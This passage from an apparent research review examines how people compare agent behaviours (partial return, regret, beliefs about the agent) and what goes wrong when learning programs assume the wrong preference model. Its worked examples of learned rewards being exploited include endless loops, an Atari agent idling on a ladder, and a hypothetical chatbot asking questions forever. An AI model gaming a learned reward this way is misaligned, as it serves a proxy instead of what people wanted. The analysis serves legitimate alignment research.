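| Wording of the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | < 0.05 |
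| Wording of the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | 0.685 |
| Wording, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | 0.876 |
| Wording, with random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | 0.412 |

Since the control groups already matched regret more often than partial return, the attempts to move people towards regret had less room to succeed.

### Showing people the number

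In the first experiment, everyone answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each drive's partial return next to it. Another saw each drive's regret and the two best possible scores that are subtracted to get it. The control group saw only the drives. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers, but both displays had a large effect on the answers.

The comparison is flawed because the groups judged different mixes of pairs. The group sizes in the table count only the first of two stages. The second stage added 25 people who saw partial return, 22 who saw regret and 8 controls, and one drive in each pair ended early. These pairs made up 46% of the partial return group's total, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. They are probably easier to judge, since a drive that ends early has usually reached the destination or hit a sheep.

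If the match rates cover both stages, the different mix could explain only part of the increase. Even if people had matched the target model on every second-stage pair, the mix alone would have raised the rates to only about 65% for partial return and 67% for regret.

In *Residual Reward Models*, the number shown on the screen did not always determine the volunteers' choices, although the interface offered it only as a reference for ambiguous pairs. Displaying such numbers is a proof of concept, since a researcher who could calculate them would already know the reward.

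### Training people to use a rule

Training people doesn't require knowing the reward of the task they will judge. One group learned to calculate a drive's "score so far", which is its partial return. Another learned to calculate its "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the best return still available. Both drives in a pair started in the same cell, so ranking them by this second score is the same as ranking them by regret.

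Each trained person then practised on 18 pairs: six without guidance, six after learning the rule, and six after a warning against the rival rule. They got feedback on the last twelve. In the main task, all three groups judged the same 500 pairs, and each person judged 50 of them.

The increase was significant for both rules, but the groups differed in the question they answered as well as in their training. Control participants answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained on partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" and those trained on regret answered a question about the biggest possible final score. A correct answer to either of the last two questions shows that someone can calculate the quantity, not that they prefer segments that score well on it.

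A survey after the task suggests that people can apply partial return while often disagreeing with it. People rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

In the next experiment, people had the same training with the delivery van but then judged a spaceship game with different rewards. An ordinary move had a reward of −5 and a move into an asteroid field had a reward of −15. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not.

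Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. People trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a 7-point scale where 7 means "very difficult", compared with 1.2 for people trained in partial return. They also rated their ability to work out the number lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is close to "very easy", so fatigue may be only part of the explanation. The control group's high match with regret may be another part.

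The researchers add that the control group followed regret more closely than the trained people followed partial return. The control group's match rate was lower (72.9% versus 86.3%), so this claim must refer to the logistic loss.

### Changing only the question

In the wording experiment, the control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to favour partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one meant to favour regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers picked these wordings by voting among themselves.

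Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about 10 percentage points. People still looked ahead, though, because their answers varied with how much each drive had improved the van's position. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference, possibly because people already take "which do you prefer?" as a question about the quality of the driving.

The last experiment used the delivery grid with random tunnels, where regret and change in expected return differ. The wording for regret stayed the same. The question for change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither wording made people's answers match its intended measure significantly better.

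But the question meant to favour change in expected return made people's answers fit regret significantly better. This may be because someone choosing a path "to start with" imagines setting out again. The tunnel could then lead somewhere else, so the decision to enter it would matter more than the lucky exit in the video.

This result could also be due to chance. Two wordings and two models allow four tests, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The paper reports p < 0.05 in the main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix, so it is unclear whether the result would pass.

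### What nine or ten people can show

Most of these experiments had only nine or ten people per group. As in the original delivery study, the p-values are probably too small, because the tests treated each person's answers as independent.

A few individuals can also shift a small group's results. In a group of ten, one person who answers at random instead of matching the model 75% of the time lowers the group's rate by 2.5 points. The effect of regret training was 6.6 points, so two or three unusual people could account for it. The effects of training on partial return were more than 20 points, which is much harder to explain this way.

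The data would allow a better test, because each control participant in the training experiment had a counterpart in each trained group who judged the same 50 trajectory pairs. A researcher could compare these ten pairs of people. The p-value could be as low as 0.002, so even ten pairs are enough to detect a shift that nearly everyone shares. The paper's tests on the match rates are less helpful, since some of their p-values don't fit the rates. For example, it reports p = 0.049 for the increase from 60.0% to 86.3%, but with up to 500 answers in each group, the value should be far smaller.

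The researchers also excluded people who failed a test of the task's rules. In the training experiment, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Regret training may therefore have taught people the task as well as how to judge by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this can't be the main effect of their interventions, because understanding the rewards better should make people's answers fit both models better. Answers from people trained on partial return fitted the partial return model better than the control group's did, but fitted the regret model worse.

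### A car that drives well or badly

These interventions changed what people thought their task was. Dandekar and colleagues kept the question the same and tried to change what people believed about the agent. They collected answers from 259 people about a simulated self-driving car. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video.

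Each person then compared 15 randomly chosen pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same route for the same length of time. In one clip, the car drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake, and in the other it drove more cautiously. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver on a single-lane road in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

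The instructions described the answers as a way to improve the car, not as ratings of the clips. The researchers wanted people to think about how a learning car might behave in similar situations and after the clip ended.

After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight to get equal groups of 46. They used only answers that people had marked as extremely confident and averaged them for each person, which avoids treating one person's answers as independent.

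| Comparison | p-value |
|---|---|
| Any difference among the three groups | 0.033 |
| Unsafe video and safe video | 0.015 |
| Unsafe video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video and no video | 0.847 |

People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. In random pairs of one person from each group, ignoring ties, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, so the study doesn't establish which video had the effect.

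The confidence filter makes the result harder to interpret because the videos came before the comparisons, so they may have changed which pairs people felt sure about as well as which clip they preferred. Someone who has just seen a crash might become confident about the riskiest overtaking clips and less sure about the rest. The two averages would then cover different pairs. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter as a quality check because, in their experience, people who report low confidence on online platforms have often rushed or not paid attention.

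It is also uncertain whether beliefs about the car caused the shift. To check this, the researchers asked people who had seen a video to say which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4, a language model, rate the comments for safety. Comments after the crash video got lower ratings. But people wrote them right after watching the crash, so they may have been describing the video. A crash could also make people more cautious about driving in general. Another group that watched a different car crash would help to separate these explanations.

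If labelers' beliefs about the agent affect their answers, researchers can try to make those beliefs accurate. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labelers about the agent's known limits and regularly showing them clips of its current behaviour. They warn that the clips must be representative, since selectively chosen ones could steer labelers towards the answers a company wants.

A simulated grid with dangerous cliff cells illustrates the benefit of accurate beliefs about the agent. An agent that acted at random half the time had an average return of −8.5 when the simulated labeler assumed it made no mistakes, and −7.4 when the labeler knew its error rate. An agent that made no mistakes had an average return of 7.9 when the labeler knew this, and 3.5 when the labeler assumed it acted at random half the time. However, an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did best when the labeler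 wrongly assumed it made no mistakes.

### Praise for a dog that improves

Evidence that people take the agent's skill into account is older than the regret model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After each step, they set a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

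The dog followed a script. In the first two rounds it took a bad route through the forbidden cells, an acceptable detour, or the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same in all three groups.

| First two rounds | Change in the third round | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
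|---|---|---|---|
| Bad route | Improves | 9.8 | 24 |
| Detour | Stays the same | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | Gets worse | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The group that saw an improvement differed significantly from each of the others (p < 0.01).

MacGlashan and colleagues explain this with the advantage under the agent's current policy, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions lead to total returns of 0, 4 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of 4 and deserves praise if the agent usually takes the worst action, but it has an advantage of −6 if the agent usually takes the best one.

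Advantage explains only part of the data. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the advantage of that choice is zero, but people gave the dog clearly negative feedback. They were no harsher on the dog that got worse. Regret predicts these results better, because the detour falls equally short of the best route in both cases. Trainers may combine the two standards, punishing a step that falls short of the best one unless it is an improvement.

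This experiment used ratings of single steps, and its result may not apply to comparisons. In the example with three actions, the middle action is rated 4 or −6, depending on the agent's usual behaviour. But its rating is always 4 higher than the worst action's, because the value of the agent's usual behaviour cancels when two actions start from the same state. A labeler would therefore prefer the middle action 98% of the time in both cases. Beliefs about the agent affect such comparisons only if they change what the labeler expects after each action, as they might for a car that has started to overtake.

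Later work adds little direct evidence. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports real-time feedback from 50 people on agents in three games. People often gave very different feedback on stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical but occurred at least 100 steps apart. They may have adjusted their standards as they watched, but random or delayed reactions could produce the same pattern. A review of reward shaping, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still cites the 2017 study for the claim that such feedback is better represented as an advantage than as a reward.

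### What a fixed score can't explain

If a segment's score $f(\sigma)$ depends only on the segment, the logistic formula gives the same probability for a pair even when a researcher rewords the question or shows a video first. If randomly assigned groups answer differently about the same pairs, and the difference isn't due to chance or noise, no fixed $f$ can explain both sets of answers.

This rules out partial return with a fixed reward. It also rules out a fixed history-dependent reward, even one that gives every segment its own number, because each segment's number would be the same for both groups. Regret fails too if the reward, the environment and the optimal policy are fixed. The argument resembles the test that keeps two segments the same and changes the map around them, except that here the labeler's instructions or beliefs change.

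| Explanation | Could a video of the car crashing change the answers? |
|---|---|
| Partial return with a fixed reward | No |
| History-dependent reward, fixed for each segment | No |
| Regret with a fixed optimal policy | No |
| Regret, if the labeler now thinks the steering is unreliable | Yes, because the best route for such a car may be different |
| Bootstrapped return | Yes, because the labeler expects a worse future after a risky clip |
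| Belief-based score | Yes, because the labeler expects the car to make more mistakes |
| Any of these scores, if the video changes what people value | Yes |

The fourth row shows that the driving study doesn't refute regret in general. A labeler can attribute clumsiness to the car's policy, as in the belief-based score, or to how the car responds to its controls. In the second case, the labeler can still judge by regret, measured against the best driving possible for an unreliable car. Dandekar and colleagues didn't fit the competing scores to their human data, so the study doesn't show which account better explains the labelers' judgments.

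Noise is another possible explanation. If an intervention makes people answer more or less carefully, their percentages move away from 50% or towards it, even if the score stays the same. Noise can't easily explain the training experiment, where the answers moved towards partial return and away from regret. It is harder to rule out in the driving study, because Cliff's delta doesn't show whether the majority changed sides on any pair.

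When all labelers see the same question and have similar beliefs about the agent, a fixed score may describe their answers well, and that score could still be history-dependent. A single score is less likely to fit all the answers in a dataset that combines several wordings of the question or was collected over weeks in which the agent improved.

A more sceptical reading is that people have no stable preference for any score to describe. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelers often construct an answer on the spot from whatever seems relevant, or answer without having an opinion. It found that people's inconsistency was systematic in two datasets about language models. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that labelers didn't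 notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences.

These findings are a reason for caution, but they don't fit the grid experiments well. Ghafouri and colleagues propose that a genuine preference should survive a change to an equivalent wording. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is not equivalent to "Which path do you prefer?", so a person with stable preferences could answer the two differently. They also accept that stable preferences are more likely when one option is clearly better, which is often the case when a van drives away from its destination.

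## What goes wrong when the wrong model is fitted

A program that learns from comparisons has to assume some preference model, and people may not follow it. The harm depends partly on how the program uses the function it fits, because an error that is harmless in one use can ruin another. The program can treat the function as a reward, which the agent adds up over time, or as a score for picking the best action at each step.

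### Optimal advantages used as a reward

If labelers judge by regret and the program assumes partial return, a flexible enough program fits the optimal advantage $A^*$ and treats it as the reward. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent trained on the exact advantages still learns an optimal policy. Their proof covers any reward whose highest value in every state is 0:

1. No reward is positive, so no return can be above 0.
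2. Every state has an action with a reward of 0, so an agent that always picks such actions gets a return of exactly 0.
3. Every state therefore has a value of 0, and an action is optimal exactly when its own reward is 0.

Optimal advantages meet this condition by definition, and the actions with an advantage of 0 are exactly those optimal under the true reward. The argument holds for any discount factor, so guessing it wrong does no harm here.

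Advantages can even speed up learning, because the agent is penalized for a mistake immediately instead of many steps later. Knox and colleagues fitted scores to 100,000 error-free simulated answers in each of 100 grids. Agents learned faster from these scores than from the true reward. This may help explain why programs that assume partial return often work well even though the model fits human answers poorly. But if the scores are advantages, the training is unnecessary, since the agent could take the action with the highest score.

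### A loop worth repeating

Fitted scores only approximate the advantages. In the corridor, a step right should score 0 and a step left −2. Suppose the program adds 3 to the score of every step out of cells 1 and 3, an error that comparisons of two-step segments can't reveal.

Stepping right still has the highest score in each cell, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring step walks straight to the goal. An agent that maximises the sum of the scores can instead go back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, gaining 1 per round trip, because stepping left from cell 3 now earns 1 and stepping right from cell 2 earns 0. If the error were 1 instead of 3, each round trip would lose 1 and this agent would also go to the goal.

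Knox and colleagues predicted that loops, segments that start and end in the same state, would determine when the two kinds of agent differ. An agent that adds up scores without discounting never finishes if some loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Either behaviour can be wrong, since some tasks should end and others should continue.

The test used 90 small grids, 30 of them designed so that the best policy never finished. It varied the number of simulated regret-based answers in the training set (10, 100 or 1,000), the segment length (one or two steps) and whether the answers contained errors, for a total of 1,080 runs. The two kinds of agent performed differently in only 75 runs, and the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. In the other two, both were near-optimal.

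When the researchers shifted the scores so that the best score in each state was 0, the two agents performed identically. They advise against this fix because it could change the optimal policy if labelers judge by partial return. They prefer to include segments that continue past the end of an episode, which helps without assuming either preference model. They warn that the fitted scores still often give the agent an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

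### Means treated as ends

A program can make a worse mistake by giving a state a high reward because it leads to something good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go with an example that has three states:

- In the **common state**, the reward is 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$.
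- At the **instrumental goal**, the reward is −1. The agent can stay or move on.
- At the **terminal goal**, the reward is a large number $M$. The agent then returns to the common state.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$. Leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, so a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

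Suppose the learned reward mixes the true reward with the optimal value of each state. Only differences in value matter here, so the table sets the value of the common state to 0.

| Function the agent maximises | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal | Average if it keeps moving | Average if it stays at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 100 | 0.97 | −1 |
| 95% reward, 5% value | 3.9 | 100 | 1.02 | 3.9 |
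| Value alone | 97.1 | 99.0 | 1.92 | 97.1 |

If value makes up only 5% of the mix, the agent prefers to stay at the instrumental goal forever, and in this example anything above about 2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. This happens because the agent can visit the terminal goal only rarely but can collect the reward for the instrumental goal at every step.

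They also show how ordinary comparisons can produce such a reward. Suppose labelers judge by bootstrapped return and compare two single transitions from the same state. The program fits a partial-return model with one reward for each state, including the state where the transition ends. The starting state cancels, so the answers depend only on the values of the two states that follow. With unlimited data, the fitted reward is the labelers' value function plus a constant, if the comparisons link all the states. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and correct values, the agent then gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.01. Longer segments give a mixture of reward and value.

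Value is much more dangerous than advantage as a reward because the agent collects it again on every visit. Advantage measures what an action gains or loses, so staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of about −2 in this example, and an agent trained on exact advantages would leave.

The closest real case that Marklund and colleagues describe comes from Borja Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 experiments with Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward favours short periods of resistance, the therapist could keep asking for those and never cure the patient. Marklund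 and colleagues acknowledge that learned rewards in realistic settings are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value, so their theorem doesn't directly cover these cases.

### Which learners cope with which answers

Marklund and Van Roy compare three kinds of labeler with three kinds of learning program. In the table, "yes" means that with unlimited data the program learns a reward that ranks policies as the labelers would.

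| Labelers judge by | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes summed advantages | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Summed advantages, with correct beliefs about the environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summed advantages, with wrong beliefs about the environment | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The table's row for labelers who sum advantages applies when the program has a correct model of the environment. Its "yes" answers hold only for the environment in which the labelers compared trajectories, so the agent could still go wrong if a second exit were added.

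The "no" in the first row comes from an example with a good state and a bad state. In the good state, staying has a slightly negative reward, say −0.1, and moving to the bad state has a reward of 0. Every action in the bad state has a reward of −1. Labelers who judge single steps by partial return choose moving over staying 52% of the time, because they count only the immediate reward. A program that assumes regret therefore treats moving as the best action in the good state. The agent then averages between −0.5 and −1 per step, although staying in the good state would give it −0.1. A program that assumes partial return would learn from the same labels that moving has the higher immediate reward, but it would also count the later penalties when training the agent.

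In the third row, if labelers wrongly believe that a grid wraps around, an agent trained by any of the three programs will keep trying to move left into the wall at the left edge.

When labelers judge by bootstrapped return but the program assumes partial return, the learned ranking of actions can depend on which pairs the researcher shows. Suppose action $a$ has a reward of 0 and action $b$ has a reward of 0.5, and each can lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth −1. If $a$ leads to the better state and $b$ to the worse one, labelers prefer $a$ 82% of the time. If the outcomes are reversed, they prefer $b$ 92% of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, $b$ wins 55% of the comparisons, and a program that fits one reward to each action ranks them correctly. If the first pair appears four times as often as the second, $a$ wins 67% and the program wrongly ranks $a$ higher, even with more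 data in the same proportions.

Bootstrapped return does best in this comparison, partly because it reduces to partial return when all values are set to zero. But the table omits labelers who give the first state's value half weight, as people did in the delivery task, and labelers whose reward depends on history.

### A memory for a gate that is gone

A program that assumes a history-dependent reward can also mistake value for reward. This is an inference from the definitions of the scores, not an experimental result.

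In the corridor where a gate opens once the agent reaches cell 0, a model with memory can fit regret-based answers by storing whether the agent has been there. Its memory then tracks what the agent can still achieve, but the program treats the result as part of the reward.

Now suppose someone removes the gate, so that an agent in cell 2 could reach the goal in two steps. The fitted score is −2 for stepping right from cell 2 and −1 for stepping right from cell 3, because that second step used to mean walking into the closed gate. Going to cell 0 first and then to the goal has a total score of 0, so the agent takes six steps instead of two. A program that had learned the true reward would send it straight to the goal.

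If people really wanted the agent to visit cell 0 first, the same detour would be correct. The comparisons from the original corridor fit both explanations, so they can't establish whether the program's memory should still matter after the gate is gone. The closest published support is Marklund and Van Roy's analysis of labelers with wrong beliefs, in which the program also learns scores that make sense in one environment and uses them in another.

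### A regret model for the door and the alarm

The opposite mistake is to fit a regret model when the reward depends on history. Suppose labelers in the hallway add up the rewards for opening the door, which are +1 with the alarm off and −1 with it on. They compare all nine two-step segments equally often, and every segment starts with the alarm on. The program doesn't record the alarm, so it has to give each action a single advantage.

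Opening the door lowers the total in four of the five segments that contain it. The best fit therefore ranks switching the alarm off first, waiting second and opening the door last. An agent that follows this ranking switches the alarm off and keeps pressing the switch forever. It earns nothing, although it could earn +1 per step by opening the door repeatedly.

This too is a worked example rather than a published experiment. A partial-return model without the alarm would produce the same ranking, so the failure comes from the missing information, not from the regret assumption. The program's poor predictions would at least provide a warning, since it predicts an even split between switching the alarm off before opening the door and switching it off afterwards, while 88% of labelers prefer switching it off before.

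### Learning a policy without a reward

Some methods learn a policy directly, which avoids mistaking advantages for rewards. But they still assume a preference model, so they can still misinterpret people's answers.

Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced one such method, contrastive preference learning, in 2023. It assumes that labelers judge by regret. In a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness in the agent's choices, an action's optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the optimal policy. The program can therefore replace the advantages in the preference model with the policy itself:

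$$f(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale. With $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, a policy that steps right 88% of the time in the corridor gives the walk from cell 1 to cell 3 a score of −0.25 and the walk back a score of −4.25. The difference is 4, the same as under regret. Fitting the policy needs no further reinforcement learning, and the agent never adds up scores, so it can't get trapped in loops. But the method fails in the example with the good and bad states, as the regret model does, and it provides no reward to reuse if the map changes.

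*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* used a variant of this method to learn safe behaviour in six simulated tasks. Its agents averaged 92% of the task performance of agents given the safety rules, compared with 93% for a variant that learned a reward. Each variant learned from simulated answers that followed its own preference model, so the experiment doesn't show how well either performs when the answers follow a different model.

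SP3O, the method of Assmus and colleagues, assumes that labelers add the rewards in a segment to an estimate of what would follow under the policy they are watching. It works in repeated rounds:

1. The current policy generates episodes, and the program cuts them into segments.
2. Many labelers compare each pair, and the program converts the share who prefer each segment into a difference in scores.
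3. The program makes the actions in higher-scoring segments more likely, while limiting how far the policy can change in one round.

If labelers also subtract the value of the first state, the average direction of the update shouldn't change, at least before the program applies these limits, because the agent's actions can't affect where a segment starts. The method may therefore be less sensitive to the weight labelers give that state, although Assmus and colleagues didn't test this.

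Comparing segments can provably give the right direction for improving the policy over whole episodes. Short segments rely more on the labelers' error-prone estimates of the future, while long segments provide fewer comparisons for the same amount of viewing. In three simulated robot tasks, at least one segment length beat all competing methods when episodes were longest.

The set-up of these experiments, with 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, implies that each training run needed about 4.5 million simulated answers. The simulated labelers estimated future value from what happened later in the episode, which people could not do. In a test on reducing toxic language, a program chose whichever sentence was less toxic, so its answers didn't depend on future value.

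Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, introduce RePO, which defines regret differently:

$$\text{regret}(s,a)=V^{\pi^*}(s)-Q^{\mu}(s,a)$$

For a language model, $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next step, and $\mu$ is the policy of the model that wrote the response. The standard definition assumes optimal behaviour after the step, while this one assumes the original model continues with its usual mistakes. RePO turns this definition into a training objective with two parts. The first matches direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that also trains language models without a separate reward model. The second accounts for how far the rest of the response departs from what the trained model would write.

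The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which draws on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Arena-Hard results are win rates in percent, as judged by a language model. GSM8K and MATH are mathematics tests, scored by the percentage of correct answers.

| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
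| Arena-Hard, 4 billion parameters | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.7 billion parameters | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K, 4 billion parameters | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH, 1.7 billion parameters | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH, 4 billion parameters | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beats DPO in every row, but KTO beats RePO in four of the six. The training labels were synthetic or depended on whether an answer was correct, so the results support RePO as a training method but provide no evidence that people judge by regret.

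A further experiment tested whether RePO already favours complete solutions over incomplete ones. The researchers cut the endings off correct solutions and added the shortened versions as rejected examples. For the smaller model, DPO's score on GSM8K rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO's stayed close to 80%. But in the paper's main results, DPO scored 77.3% without these examples, so it is unclear how much they helped.

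### One response at a time

When labelers compare two chatbot responses, their choices mean the same thing under partial return and regret if the conversation then ends. If it continues, the choices mean different things under the two models, but the data still can't separate the models because each segment has only one step. A program can fit any score to each combination of conversation and response, and that score could be an immediate reward, an advantage, or a reward plus the value of the conversation that follows.

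The usual training method also hides the difference, because the program and the chatbot's behaviour are the same whether the learned score is interpreted as a reward or as an optimal advantage. Knox and colleagues point out that developers often learn a score for each response and then train the chatbot to maximise it without counting later turns. If the score is a reward, this amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, which is hard to justify in a long conversation. If it is an optimal advantage, the method is correct, because the advantage already includes the effect on later turns.

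The interpretation matters when developers train a chatbot to maximise the total score over a whole conversation. Suppose labelers prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because they expect the question to lead to a better answer later. If the program treats this preference as a reward for asking questions, the chatbot could raise its total score by asking one after another and never answering. This hypothetical example has the same structure as the case of the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder.
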